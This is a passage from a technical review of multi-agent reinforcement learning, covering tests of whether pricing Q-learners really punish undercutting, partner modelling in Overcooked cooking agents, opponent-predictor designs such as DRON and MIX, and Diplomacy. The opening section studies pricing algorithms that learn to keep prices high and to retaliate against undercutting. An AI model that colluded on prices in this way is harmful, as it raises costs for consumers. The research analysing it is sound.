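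The two results are compatible because, in the original test, the cheater returns to its own learned policy after the first period, and that policy often sets prices that a planner would avoid. A planner could, for example, undercut, choose whatever price gets the competitor to raise its price soonest, and then undercut again. Some of the loss that looks like punishment by the competitor therefore probably comes from the cheater's own later prices.

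This is strong evidence that the learned reactions wouldn't deter a competitor with foresight, though they may still have discouraged undercutting during training. Late in training, an algorithm that explores usually tries one unusual price and then returns to its learned policy. Deviations of this kind lose money in 92% of pairs, so the algorithm would learn not to undercut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that retaliation may stabilise prices against such simple deviations. In that case, the algorithm keeps its price high out of learned habit, and continues to do so because it never tries the longer plans that would be profitable.

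### How far the result reaches

The 17.5% figure conflicts with a claim in the original study. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of the sessions, both algorithms played a best response in the states they reached, and that the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2%. They concluded that there was "very little scope for exploiting the algorithms", even for a clever opponent.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two studies calculated different things. They read the original procedure as checking whether an algorithm could gain by changing one price and then returning to its own policy. The 2020 study's description partly supports this reading, since it mentions solving a system of linear equations, and the equation for an optimal plan isn't linear because it contains a maximum. But the same passage describes the result as a best response to the competitor's policy. Applying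 the newer calculation to the original policies would settle the question.

Differences in training might also matter. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained for a fixed two million steps and restarted the market from a random state every 10,000 steps. To check whether these choices affected the results, they trained five more pairs without restarts, using the original stopping rule.

| Test | 1,024 pairs | Five pairs, original stopping rule |
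|---|---|---|
| One-period undercut loses money | 92% of pairs | 5 of 5 pairs |
| Algorithm undercuts a grim-trigger seller | 77% of algorithms | 4 of 5 algorithms |
| Average gain from the best deviation | 17.5% | 10.4% |

With longer training, the gain from the best deviation is smaller but still large. The drop suggests that more training brings the algorithms closer to a best response, though five pairs are too few for a reliable estimate. Results on finer price grids also hint that the training budget matters, since a finer grid means a larger table, which needs more experience to fill. With 100 possible prices, the fixed budget produced a collusion index of only 0.24, while Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70% with the same number of prices. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures prices and the second profits.

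These results all concern lookup tables, but neural networks might learn differently because experience with one price also changes their estimates for similar prices. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained pairs of neural networks in a version of the same market where they could set any price within a range. After about 50,000 periods, much sooner than the Q-learners, they had an average profit gain of about 30%. A one-period undercut was unprofitable in 36% of tests. Where it was profitable, it raised the undercutter's profits by at most about 1%.

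Frick found reactions that looked like punishment in the cases that passed the test, but passing isn't proof of punishment. After 10,000 periods, 41% of undercuts were already unprofitable, but prices were still close to the competitive level, where there is little to gain from undercutting anyway. Frick also reports that a different training method reached profit gains above 80% in around 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever the competitor did. Frick doesn't calculate the best longer deviation, so the study doesn't show whether the networks that passed would deter a competitor that plans ahead.

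### Real punishment and the people who face it

In theory, Q-learning can produce high prices with or without retaliation. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that Q-learners can get stuck at a high price because they never learn that undercutting is more profitable. If all stored values start at zero and the algorithms happen to try only the high price while exploring, they will keep charging it. The same process can lock in the competitive price. They also give conditions on the stored values under which an algorithm plays grim trigger, and show that two such algorithms are in equilibrium if they weight future profits heavily enough. These conditions concern the stored values at the end of exploration, not how often training produces those values.

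Training can produce a deterrent at least sometimes, as it did in the smaller market. That market has six prices, so each algorithm's table has only 36 states, and the algorithm can try each price in each state many times. Q-learners have also learned the same rule in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The rule may be harder to learn in a market with 225 states, where the algorithms can settle on many different high prices.

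Normann and colleagues tested their algorithm with people, so their experiment is a partner-swap test of a rule that really deters. One group could hand over pricing to the frozen algorithm at the start of each of five games, a second group only received price recommendations from it, and a third had no algorithm. Prices in the first game were highest in the group that could hand over pricing, but by the last game they were highest in the group without the algorithm.

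This was partly because participants undercut the algorithm's prices or overrode its recommendations. The algorithm punished undercutting as it had in training, but the punishment could prevent a first undercut only if the participant expected it and cared enough about the later loss.

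## Overcooked: when agents come to model their partners

Overcooked is a video game in which players run a kitchen together. Researchers study cooperation using a simplified version in which two cooks move around a small grid. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns both players 20 points, so neither can gain at the other's expense. At each step, both cooks act at the same time. Each can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it, for example by dropping an onion into a pot.

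The five standard kitchens require different ways of sharing the work. In Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a loop and block each other unless they go in the same direction. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates them, so one has to pass onions and dishes across while the other cooks and serves.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues built this version of Overcooked for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) to test whether self-play prepares an agent to work with people. They suspected that it doesn't, because the other player's mistakes help the agent in a competitive game but hurt it in a cooperative one. In one of their examples, an agent in a competitive game expects perfect play and chooses a move worth 3 points, but gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the agent chooses a move worth 8 with a perfect partner, but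 gets 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

### Self-play agents with human partners

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing and trained networks to imitate them. They made two of these human models from separate halves of the recordings, one for training agents and one for testing them. Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the test model. An agent trained by reinforcement learning alongside the training model did much better with the test model.

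They then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model again scored significantly higher than the self-play agent, though by less than in simulation. The researchers had excluded 41 games, many because the participants seemed more interested in obstructing the agent than in cooking. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

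The self-play agents followed rigid routines. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the other. In Coordination Ring, they played as if traffic flowed one way on any given errand, and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. Some people learned to work around these habits, for instance by keeping clear of the one route the agent would take, so part of the anticipation in these teams came from the human.

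The agent trained with a human model used both pots, and gave way on some errands but kept to its route on others. Its network had no memory, so it could react to where the person was standing and what they were carrying, but couldn't learn about a particular person from what they had done earlier. During training, the human model was simply part of the environment, and a learned habit fitted to that environment is enough to explain why the agent seemed to adapt to its partner.

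Carroll and colleagues also tried explicit planning in two of the kitchens. One planner worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, took the first step, and planned again after seeing what the partner did. It did well with a copy of itself but badly with the test model, largely because its plans relied on the partner moving much faster than it did. A planner that used the test model itself to predict the partner's moves did well. But when the planner used the other human model to predict the test model's moves, it often got stuck in loops and delivered little or nothing. The planners and human models all chose their moves without randomness in this experiment, which made loops more likely. Still, the planner with the wrong partner model did worse than an agent trained with that same human model.

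### A population of training partners

Because recording people is expensive, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the human model with a varied set of artificial partners, a method they call Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points, so that some might prefer moving clockwise and others anticlockwise. To represent different levels of skill, they saved each agent before training, when it had reached half its final reward, and at the end. They then froze all 96 versions and trained a new agent to cooperate with them. The frozen partners couldn't learn, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

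The less skilled versions turned out to be essential. The scores below are soups delivered per game, averaged over the five kitchens.

| Test partner | Trained with all three skill levels | Trained with finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The number of partners mattered less. The score with the human imitation was 8.4 when the population had four self-play agents instead of 32, and 10.8 when it had 128.

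In a study with 114 people, teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with a self-play agent or an agent trained with a human model. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner, though only slightly over the agent trained with a human model (p = 0.047). It used the two pots slightly more evenly than people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

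This agent did have a memory, so it could have worked out what kind of partner it was facing, but Strouse and colleagues didn't look inside the network to check. It also didn't adapt to every partner. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen that serves both onion and tomato soup, where a person collected only tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners had differed in skill and routine, but they had all learned from the same reward and had no individual preferences.

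### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations

Training with varied partners might help by exposing the agent to new situations, which has little to do with modelling those partners. A new partner leaves onions in odd places and stands in unusual spots. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues tested this explanation in *OvercookedV2* (2025). They paired independently trained agents, saved every tenth situation that arose, and used these as starting positions for further self-play. Each agent still trained only with itself, but it also practised in situations that arise with unfamiliar partners.

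| Kitchen | Standard training, own copy | Standard training, stranger | Added starting positions, own copy | Added starting positions, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the other two kitchens, agents did about as well with strangers as with copies from the start. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures with new partners in Overcooked come from unfamiliar situations. Clashing routines may still explain part of the remaining gaps in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The strangers were other trained agents, and tests with them can miss weaknesses that appear with people. In Cramped Room, one of the two easy kitchens, the researchers found that older agents made no progress once a person had put plates on several counters.

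Carroll and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2019 that self-play might work better if the agent had to cope with many kitchens. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this with a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ layouts. The agent trained only with itself, yet when playing with people it scored higher than agents trained with a population of partners in one kitchen. People also rated it above every other agent in the study.

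Training with varied partners still helps, however. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on both varied partners and varied layouts. In a simple task where two agents must meet at the same goal, agents trained by self-play on many layouts handled new layouts well but scored much lower with new partners. When the layout and partner were both new, they scored about half as much as agents trained on both kinds of variety. The combined method also scored highest with 73 human participants in two Overcooked kitchens.

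*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that people use several routines in the same kitchen. In the Coordination Ring layout, its agent, trained to handle distinct ways of playing, was the only one of four to beat participants' average with an expert human partner. The researchers credit both its coverage of human routines and its ability to cope when people depart from them, though an agent can cope with such departures without a model of its partner.

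So a good score with a stranger, or even with a person, is weak evidence that the agent represents its partner. Researchers have to look at the agent's memory to find out whether it does.

### An agent that assigns the work

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) did this with a deliberately plain network. Its memory was a list of 128 numbers, updated at every step. It had no component for representing partners, unlike the agent in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), which has a separately supervised one. The network was rewarded only for delivering soup, apart from bonuses for cooking steps, which were phased out during the first third of training.

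The partners differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. Each partner had a cooldown for each subtask, the number of steps between its actions, so it might prepare ingredients quickly but serve slowly. The researchers drew the training cooldowns from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, and the test cooldowns were 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10. Although the lists overlap, the researchers report that the agent hadn't met any of the test partners in training.

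The agent couldn't see these numbers, but it had an extra action that set which subtask the partner worked on. This gave it a reason to find out what each partner was good at. The researchers also had to choose the agent's own speed carefully, because a faster agent settled on a policy that ignored the partner's abilities, and a slower one struggled to learn the game at all.

They compared this agent with three others:

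- a network without memory
- a network with memory that had trained with only one partner
- a network with memory that had trained with the full range of partners but couldn't set their subtasks

Across five small kitchens, the agent with memory and varied training delivered more soup to new partners than the memoryless agent or the one trained with a single partner. Its partners also spent more time on whichever subtask they did faster. The researchers trained each type of agent five times per kitchen and kept the best, so the comparison reflects good training runs rather than typical ones.

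### What the probes found

Mon-Williams and colleagues tested whether the memory contained the partner's speed by training linear probes to predict the cooldown for each subtask from the 128 numbers, averaged over the episode so far. At the first step, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. They became more accurate as the agent spent more time with its partner, and were most accurate for the agent with varied training and control over subtasks.

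The random numbers are a weak baseline because the network observes the partner throughout the episode, so almost any memory of what it saw would contain some information about speed. The probes could predict partners' speeds with some success even from the memory of the agent trained with a single partner, which had never needed to tell partners apart. The difference in probe accuracy between this agent and the one trained with varied partners is a better measure of what varied training added. The probes were tested on new episodes with the same partners they had been trained on, so their accuracy doesn't show that they would work for a partner with a new combination of speeds.

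Surprisingly, although the agent that couldn't set subtasks had trained with the full range of partners, its memory contained less information about their speeds than the memory of the agent that had trained with only one. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner models emerge when an agent can use them to influence what its partner does. This is plausible, since training on reward does little to make a network store facts that don't improve its choices.

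The two agents differ in more than how useful the information is to them, though. The agent that sets its partner's subtasks can try the partner on both and switch back and forth. For the agent without this control, the researchers changed the partner's subtask halfway through so that the agent could see both. This agent may have encoded less partly because its episodes gave it different evidence. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show both networks the same recorded episodes and then probe their memories.

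### A new partner halfway through

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the partner mid-episode without resetting the agent's memory. Half of the training episodes included such a change at an unpredictable time. In the tests, the agent spent 300 steps with a partner that was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, then 300 with one that had the opposite strengths.

Soup production fell after the change and then recovered in all three kitchens tested. The new partner spent most of its time serving, as it should have. The researchers also mapped the agent's memory in two dimensions, placing similar states close together. After the change, the memory moved from the region typical of the first kind of partner to that typical of the second.

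The network's weights were fixed during these tests, so the agent changed its behavior by updating its memory. This rules out a single fixed routine for all partners. But the agent changed its assignments only after the new partner had begun to work, and training had included many such changes. An agent following a rule such as "if soup is slow to arrive, try the partner on the other subtask" would also recover, and its memory would contain a record of the partner's speed.

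### Partners the agent cannot see

In the third experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained agents that could observe only their own location, the direction they faced and what they were holding, not their partner or the rest of the kitchen. The partner prepared ingredients, and the researchers varied its competence by making it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time.

With six new partners in each of five kitchens, the agents with memory and varied training delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode. Agents trained with a single partner delivered 5.8, and agents without memory delivered 1.08.

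The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 is good evidence that experience with varied partners helped. The memoryless score is less informative, because an agent that sees only its own square needs memory to track almost everything, including whether it has already put an onion in the pot.

Mon-Williams and colleagues say that these agents also developed internal representations of their partners, but they report only scores for them, with no probe results. A simpler possible explanation is that the agents adjusted to their partners' competence by reacting to the state of the soup. An agent could take a dish to the pot and, if it got no soup, start fetching onions itself. With a competent partner, it would usually get soup.

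This experiment also complicates the paper's conclusion about influence. The partner had only one job, so the agent had no subtasks to assign. It still did well with partners of very different ability, apparently by adjusting its own share of the work.

### Speed is not a reply

Together, the probes and the change of partner are good evidence that the first agent's memory holds an estimate of how fast its partner works. This is a partner model in the limited sense that it represents a trait. It is less certain that the agent uses the estimate to choose assignments. Its assignments match its partners' strengths, but Mon-Williams and colleagues never altered the memory to see whether the assignments would change. They propose a related future experiment in which an agent would start an episode with its memory from the end of an earlier episode with the same partner.

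A more direct test would swap memories between partners. Researchers could take the agent's memory from an episode with a fast server, insert it into an episode with a slow one, and see whether the agent assigned serving to the slow partner. If so, the partner speed stored in memory would be guiding the choice.

Even that result wouldn't amount to anticipating the partner's response. The agent's extra action controls the partner directly, so the partner always does the subtask it is given. The agent has no need to predict whether the partner will agree, refuse or do something else. Only the speed of the work is uncertain, and the agent can learn from reward to leave a partner on the subtask that has been going well.

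Zhang and colleagues come closer to prediction. Besides learning from reward, their agent learns to predict the next state of the kitchen,

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

where $z_t$ is the agent's memory and $a_t$ its own next action. Since the next state includes the partner's position, the network has to learn something about where the partner will go. Its predictions of the partner's movements were better than chance for both artificial partners and people. Removing this part of the training lowered scores with unfamiliar agents.

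The formula's prediction depends on the agent's own action, but it doesn't anticipate the partner's response to that action. Both cooks act at once, so the partner's move at step $t$ can't be a response to $a_t$. The partner could respond at step $t+1$ at the earliest, and the network isn't trained to predict that far ahead. The agent also doesn't compare predictions before it moves, because the part of the network that chooses an action takes the memory $z_t$ as input, not the predicted states. Learning to predict improves what the memory contains, but the agent may still be choosing out of habit based on that memory.

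Zhang and colleagues found that an agent behaved differently with partners from early, middle and late stages of training, and they could read the partner's stage from the agent's memory. In one position in Coordination Ring, the upper pot held two onions and the nearer pot held one. The agent tended to drop its onion in the nearer pot when its partner was skilled, but to walk to the upper pot and complete that soup itself when its partner was a beginner. Across the five kitchens, the link between the partner's stage and the agent's action in the same position was stronger than chance for every agent tested.

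The researchers attribute the first choice to the agent expecting a skilled partner to bring the missing onion. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if finishing the upper pot had earned more reward with beginners in training. They acknowledge that the memory captures broad skill and not the partner's specific intentions, and they didn't intervene on it. Changing "beginner" to "expert" in the memory would show whether the estimate of skill drives the choice of pot. To test whether the agent anticipates its partner's response, they would have to find a prediction that the partner will bring an onion if the agent uses the nearer pot, then change that prediction without changing the estimate of skill.

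## Agents given a separate opponent predictor

The cooking agent that Mon-Williams and colleagues studied came to represent its partner's speed without any component designed to do so. Engineers can also add an opponent model as a separate part of the network, with its own training target.

The usual design adds a predictor to an ordinary agent. The predictor uses what the agent has observed so far to forecast something about the other agent, such as its next action, destination or type. After a training game, the program uses a record of what the other agent did to label every earlier moment with the right answer, then adjusts the predictor to match. The labels often depend on information that the agent can't see while playing, such as the opponent's hidden position, but the agent needs them only in training. The policy receives the forecast along with its normal observation and learns from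 reward as before.

### Two kinds of forecast

Most of these predictors forecast what the other agent will do anyway. Let $h$ be the history of play, $b$ the opponent's action, and $Q(s,a,b)$ the value of playing $a$ when the opponent plays $b$. An agent that uses such a forecast directly chooses

$$\arg\max_a \sum_b p(b \mid h)\,Q(s,a,b)$$

The forecast $p(b \mid h)$ is the same for every candidate move, but anticipating a response requires $p(b \mid h, a)$, which can differ between moves.

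This difference can change which move an agent picks. In the earlier game between a leader and a follower, B always earns the leader 3, while A earns 5 if the follower is generous and 0 if it is hostile. Suppose the follower is hostile after A and generous after B, and the leader has played B in nine of the last ten rounds. A predictor that only counts past replies gives generosity a probability of 0.9, so A appears to be worth $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ and the leader picks it. With a predictor that takes the leader's move into account, the leader correctly values A at 0 and picks B.

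When both agents move at once, as in Overcooked, the simpler forecast is enough for the current step, but it doesn't cover how the other agent reacts on the next step.

### DRON: soccer and quizzes

He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an agent called DRON. It builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network. One part of DRON processes the state of the game, and another processes statistics about the opponent's past behaviour. In the simpler version, DRON-concat, later layers combine the two and output Q-values. In DRON-MoE, several sub-networks called experts each estimate the Q-values, and the opponent statistics determine the weight $w_i$ of each estimate:

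$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,Q_i(s,a)$$

One expert could then learn values for playing against attackers, and another for playing against defenders. Both versions can learn from reward alone, without explicitly predicting anything about the opponent. He and colleagues also trained variants that had to predict the opponent's action or type as an extra task.

Their soccer game is played on a 6-by-9 grid, where a player scores by carrying the ball into the opponent's goal. Before each game, the scripted opponent chose at random whether to attack or defend throughout. The baseline, DQN-world, treated the opponent as part of the environment. Each model was tested on 5,000 games after each of the last ten of fifty training epochs. Across those tests, DQN-world averaged a reward of 0.616, DRON-concat 0.660 and DRON-MoE 0.675.

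| Agent | Reward against attacker | Reward against defender |
|---|---|---|
| DQN trained only against attackers | 0.897 | 0.480 |
| DQN trained only against defenders | −0.272 | 0.504 |
| DQN-world | 0.811 | 0.498 |
| DRON-concat | 0.875 | 0.493 |
| DRON-MoE | 0.870 | 0.486 |

DRON's entire gain came from games against attackers. Even the agent trained only against attackers did nearly as well against defenders as any other agent, so recognising a defender helped little.

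The second task was quiz bowl, in which players hear a question word by word and can buzz in at any point. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 5. A separate network guessed the answer, and the agent only decided when to buzz. The statistics on the opponent included how early they usually buzzed and how often they were wrong. DRON-MoE averaged 1.29 points per question, DRON-concat 1.04, DQN-world 0.95, and an agent that ignored opponents 0.80. The largest differences were against players who usually waited until the last quarter of the question. Against them, DRON-concat averaged 0.81 points and DRON-MoE 0.56, while DQN-world lost an average of 1.01, largely because it buzzed too early with wrong answers.

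The opponents in this task were recordings of people on a quiz website. A recorded player buzzes at the same word whatever the agent does, so DRON could benefit from expecting a late buzz but had no response to anticipate. He et al. also don't report a baseline that received the same statistics without a separate opponent network, so the gain may come from the extra information rather than from how DRON processes it.

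Adding the task of predicting the opponent's buzz raised DRON-concat's quiz score from 1.04 to 1.34 but lowered DRON-MoE's from 1.29 to 1.00. He et al. suggest that the buzz labels may not match how DRON-MoE's expert networks had already divided up opponents based on reward.

### What each player thinks the other will do

Lin and colleagues point out that if an opponent is also making predictions, an agent has to model what the opponent will do, what the opponent guesses the agent will do, and so on without end. In *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2019) limit this to a fixed depth by using level-k reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't reason about its opponent. A level-1 player assumes its opponent is level 0 and chooses the best response, and a level-2 player assumes its opponent is level 1.

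Thinking further ahead helps an agent only if it is right about how far its opponent thinks. Suppose an agent playing rock-paper-scissors has chosen rock in six of the last ten rounds, and paper and scissors twice each. A level-1 opponent counts these choices and plays paper. If the agent reasons at level 2, it expects paper and plays scissors. But scissors loses to a level-3 opponent, who expects it and plays rock, and to an opponent who never reasons and simply likes rock.

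The level-2 learner in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* keeps two tables of Q-values, one for itself and one for its opponent. It estimates the opponent's values from the opponent's past rewards, which the method assumes are visible, and from how often the learner itself has chosen each action. It predicts the opponent's next action from these estimates and uses the prediction to update its own values, $Q(s,a,b)$. If it doesn't know the opponent's level, it can keep several models of the opponent and give more weight to those that predict correctly.

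Even the simplest forecast can help. In a small game described in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), two independent Q-learners converged poorly, while a learner that tracked how often its opponent chose each action reached the equilibrium that was best for it.

Level-2 reasoning takes the opponent's expectations into account, but not its response to a candidate move. The imagined level-1 opponent reacts to the agent's record, so the forecast is paper whether the agent is considering rock or scissors. For opponents who remember the previous round, Gallego and colleagues propose a forecast that combines three simpler ones:

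$$p(b_t \mid a_{t-1}, b_{t-1}, s_t) = w_1\,p(b_t \mid a_{t-1}) + w_2\,p(b_t \mid b_{t-1}) + w_3\,p(b_t \mid s_t)$$

The first term depends on the agent's own last action. An agent could anticipate responses by using this term to compare how the opponent would act next round after each move available now.

### Foraging with a limited view

In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, a paper for a May 2027 conference, Petran and Edelkamp tested when a forecast of the opponent's goal is useful. Two agents race to collect food on an 11-by-11 grid, and each sees only nearby squares. A predictor uses up to 50 past observations to produce a heatmap of where the opponent is probably heading. It is trained on finished games, in which the opponent's goal at each point is labeled as the next food it collected. The heatmap is an extra input to a DQN.

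The researchers had to train the predictor on games between scripted players before the DQN started learning. In trials without this step, the early heatmaps were little better than noise. The DQN learned to ignore them and kept ignoring them after they improved.

The baseline was the same DQN without a heatmap. Both agents trained against a "greedy" opponent that goes for the nearest food and gives up on it if the learner seems closer. They then faced a "simple" opponent that picks food at random and a "tracker" that sees the whole map and tries to beat the learner to the food nearest to it. Each setting had three training runs, with 1,000 test games per run. The results below are for a map with seven scattered pieces of food, where an even split is 3.5 each. The last column shows the predictor agent's advantage after the researchers replaced its heatmap with zeros during the test.

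| Opponent | Viewing distance | Advantage in food collected | Advantage with heatmap blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2 squares | +0.64 ± 0.20 | −0.47 |
| Greedy | 5 squares | +0.41 ± 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Simple | 2 squares | +0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.37 |
| Simple | 5 squares | +0.52 ± 0.10 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | 2 squares | +0.12 ± 0.39 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | 5 squares | +0.02 ± 0.09 | −0.10 |

Blanking the heatmap removed the whole advantage in five of the six cases, which is good evidence that the policy uses the heatmap. But the agent had never trained with a blank heatmap, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. With only three runs per setting, the small differences in the table are unreliable. The simple opponent was new to the DQN, but the predictor had already trained on that kind of player.

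These agents learned from targets that included three actual rewards before relying on a stored estimate. With the one-step targets of ordinary Q-learning, the baseline often failed to learn, and at the longer viewing distance all three of its runs ended below half of an even share. The predictor agent never failed like this. Against the greedy opponent, it collected 1.50 more pieces of food than the baseline, and 0.84 more even with the heatmap blanked. Much of the benefit therefore came from more stable training rather than from forecasts during play. Petran and Edelkamp can't tell whether the added stability came from predicting goals or from the history that the heatmap summarises, which the baseline never received.

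The advantage was also small where the baseline already did well. On a map with food packed closely together, the advantage against the training opponent was at most 0.23 wherever the baseline reached 90% of an even share, because losing one piece of food matters little when another is nearby. On the scattered map, giving both agents a running estimate of where the food and the opponent were had a similar effect at the longer viewing distance. The advantage against the greedy opponent fell from 0.96 to 0.04 there, averaged over both kinds of training target. At the shorter distance, the advantage was still 0.60 with the running estimate.

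Petran and Edelkamp attribute the tracker results to the fact that the tracker's goal depends on the learner, which already knows its own position. The learner might still benefit from a forecast of how the tracker would react to each move, for example to lure it away from food. The learner can't get this from its heatmap, which is the same for all four possible moves.

Results from a cyber-defence system also suggest that forecasts help most when the opponent is hard to predict. In *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), removing the opponent model lowered performance by 16 points against an attacker that probes and withdraws, and by 10 against the other attacker. The researchers removed it only from a version that already lacked another component, so these figures may not apply to the full system.

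### Predicting the effect on one's own reward

An agent may not need to predict everything its opponent does. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) uses a predator-prey game in which the prey gains a point for touching exactly one predator and loses a point for touching several. It matters a lot to the prey whether a second predator is about to arrive, but many other details of the predators' movements don't matter.

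The MIX agent has four predictors with memory, which learn to predict the opponents' next actions, what the opponents currently see, the future state of the game, and the agent's own reward over the next few steps. The reward predictor learns by picking out the total reward that followed a given moment from the totals that followed other moments. Another network combines the predictors' four internal summaries and learns, together with the policy, which ones are useful.

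The researchers compared MIX with three existing opponent-modelling methods and an agent without an opponent model. They trained each method 10 times on a small poker game, 5 or 10 times on predator-prey, 5 times on a foraging game and 20 times on a football scenario. MIX matched or beat the other methods in most settings, though the paper only plots the returns and doesn't state the size of the gains. In one version of predator-prey, an existing method that predicts future states did worse than the agent without an opponent model. The researchers attribute this to the prey's limited view.

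No single predictor was best in every environment. When the researchers gave a policy only one of the four predictors, the reward predictor did best in predator-prey and foraging but did poorly in poker, where predicting what the opponent sees, including its hidden card, worked better.

A linear probe could identify the current opponent more accurately from the reward predictor's summary than from that of an untrained network of the same design. So learning to predict the agent's reward led the network to store information about the opponent. But predicting reward is further from anticipating responses than predicting actions is. A reward forecast combines the effects of the opponents' replies into a single number, as a Q-value does, and doesn't compare how opponents would reply to different candidate moves.

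Extra training targets can also improve a network even if the policy doesn't use any forecasts. To check for this, the researchers trained an ordinary agent on the same four prediction tasks but gave it no separate predictors. MIX still did better than this agent in foraging, football and two versions of predator-prey. In the version where the prey could see every predator, the agent with the extra tasks did no better than the agent without an opponent model.

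### Choosing a strategy for a partner

In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) used forecasts to choose between complete policies in Overcooked. They trained ten varied partners for each kitchen, grouped them by how well they worked with one another's teammates, and then trained a specialist policy for each group.

The agent recognises a new partner by predicting the partner's next use of an object, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup. One general predictor has learned from all the groups, and each group also has its own predictor. At every step, the agent finds the group whose predictions have so far been closest to the general predictor's and uses that group's specialist.

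The main baseline was a single policy trained with all ten partners. The researchers tested both agents with ten new partners in each of seven kitchens. The adaptive agent matched or beat the baseline in six kitchens when it could see everything, and in all seven when its view was limited. Its scores fell when the researchers removed either the grouping or the method for choosing a specialist. In the hardest kitchen, raising the number of training partners from 5 to 75 improved the adaptive agent's scores more than the baseline's.

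Here the agent uses the forecast to identify its partner's type. It doesn't predict how the partner would respond if the agent left an onion on the counter instead of putting it in the pot. Any adjustment for the partner's response is in the specialist policy, which could have learned it as a habit.

Ni and colleagues also measured how often each method chose the same action as the new partner's original teammate. A rival method, CBPR, did so more often than theirs but scored lower on average.

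### When a better forecast doesn't help

A forecast, even a perfect one, can't raise reward if the best action is the same whatever the opponent does. In *RevengeBench* (2026), language models competed against strategies written as code. They received the opponent's true strategy, a reconstruction based on the opponent's behaviour, or no information. All five models won more often with the true strategy than with no information, but for GPT-5 this advantage shrank towards zero over five rounds as the model learned to win without help.

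In other cases the information would help, but the predictor is wrong about opponents unlike those it trained with. Sometimes the forecast is accurate but the policy doesn't use it, as happened with Petran and Edelkamp's DQN when the predictor started out untrained.

Researchers can distinguish these explanations with an ablation that replaces the agent's forecasts. They would first train another agent that receives the opponent's true goal or type. If it gets no more reward than an agent without opponent information, the best action probably doesn't depend on the opponent, or at least not in a way that this kind of training can exploit. If it gets more, they can freeze the original agent and replace its forecasts with ones from games against different opponents. These are a better substitute than zeros because the policy has learned to handle inputs like them. A policy that ignores its forecasts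 will play exactly as before. If its play changes, they can give it the true answers, and a rise in reward would mean that the predictor's errors had been lowering its reward.

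## Diplomacy: planning against a model of human players

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, make and break alliances. Agents that do well against people combine explicit planning with a forecast of what people will do. Researchers have built versions with and without each part, so they can compare what each contributes.

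The map has 75 locations, 34 of which are supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. If the game ends without a winner, a common rule gives player $i$ a score of

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

where $C_i$ is the number of supply centres player $i$ controls. Seven equally good players would average one seventh, or 14.3%.

Each turn, players write an order for each of their units, then all reveal their orders at once. A unit can hold, move to a neighbouring location, help carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. In the full game, players negotiate in private before writing their orders, and no promise is binding. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to infer one another's intentions from the moves.

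### Many ways to cooperate

Suppose Austria and Italy want to take a location from Turkey, and neither can do it alone. The attack works if one moves in and the other supports that exact move. It fails if both move or both support. Each working arrangement is stable, since neither player gains by switching roles alone. But if both players have always been the one to move in, they will both do so again and the attack will fail. The rules don't favour either arrangement, so Austria's best order depends on what this particular Italian player expects.

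In Diplomacy, unlike in Go, equilibrium play is therefore not safe against every opponent, and an agent trained only with copies of itself may learn conventions that nobody else uses.

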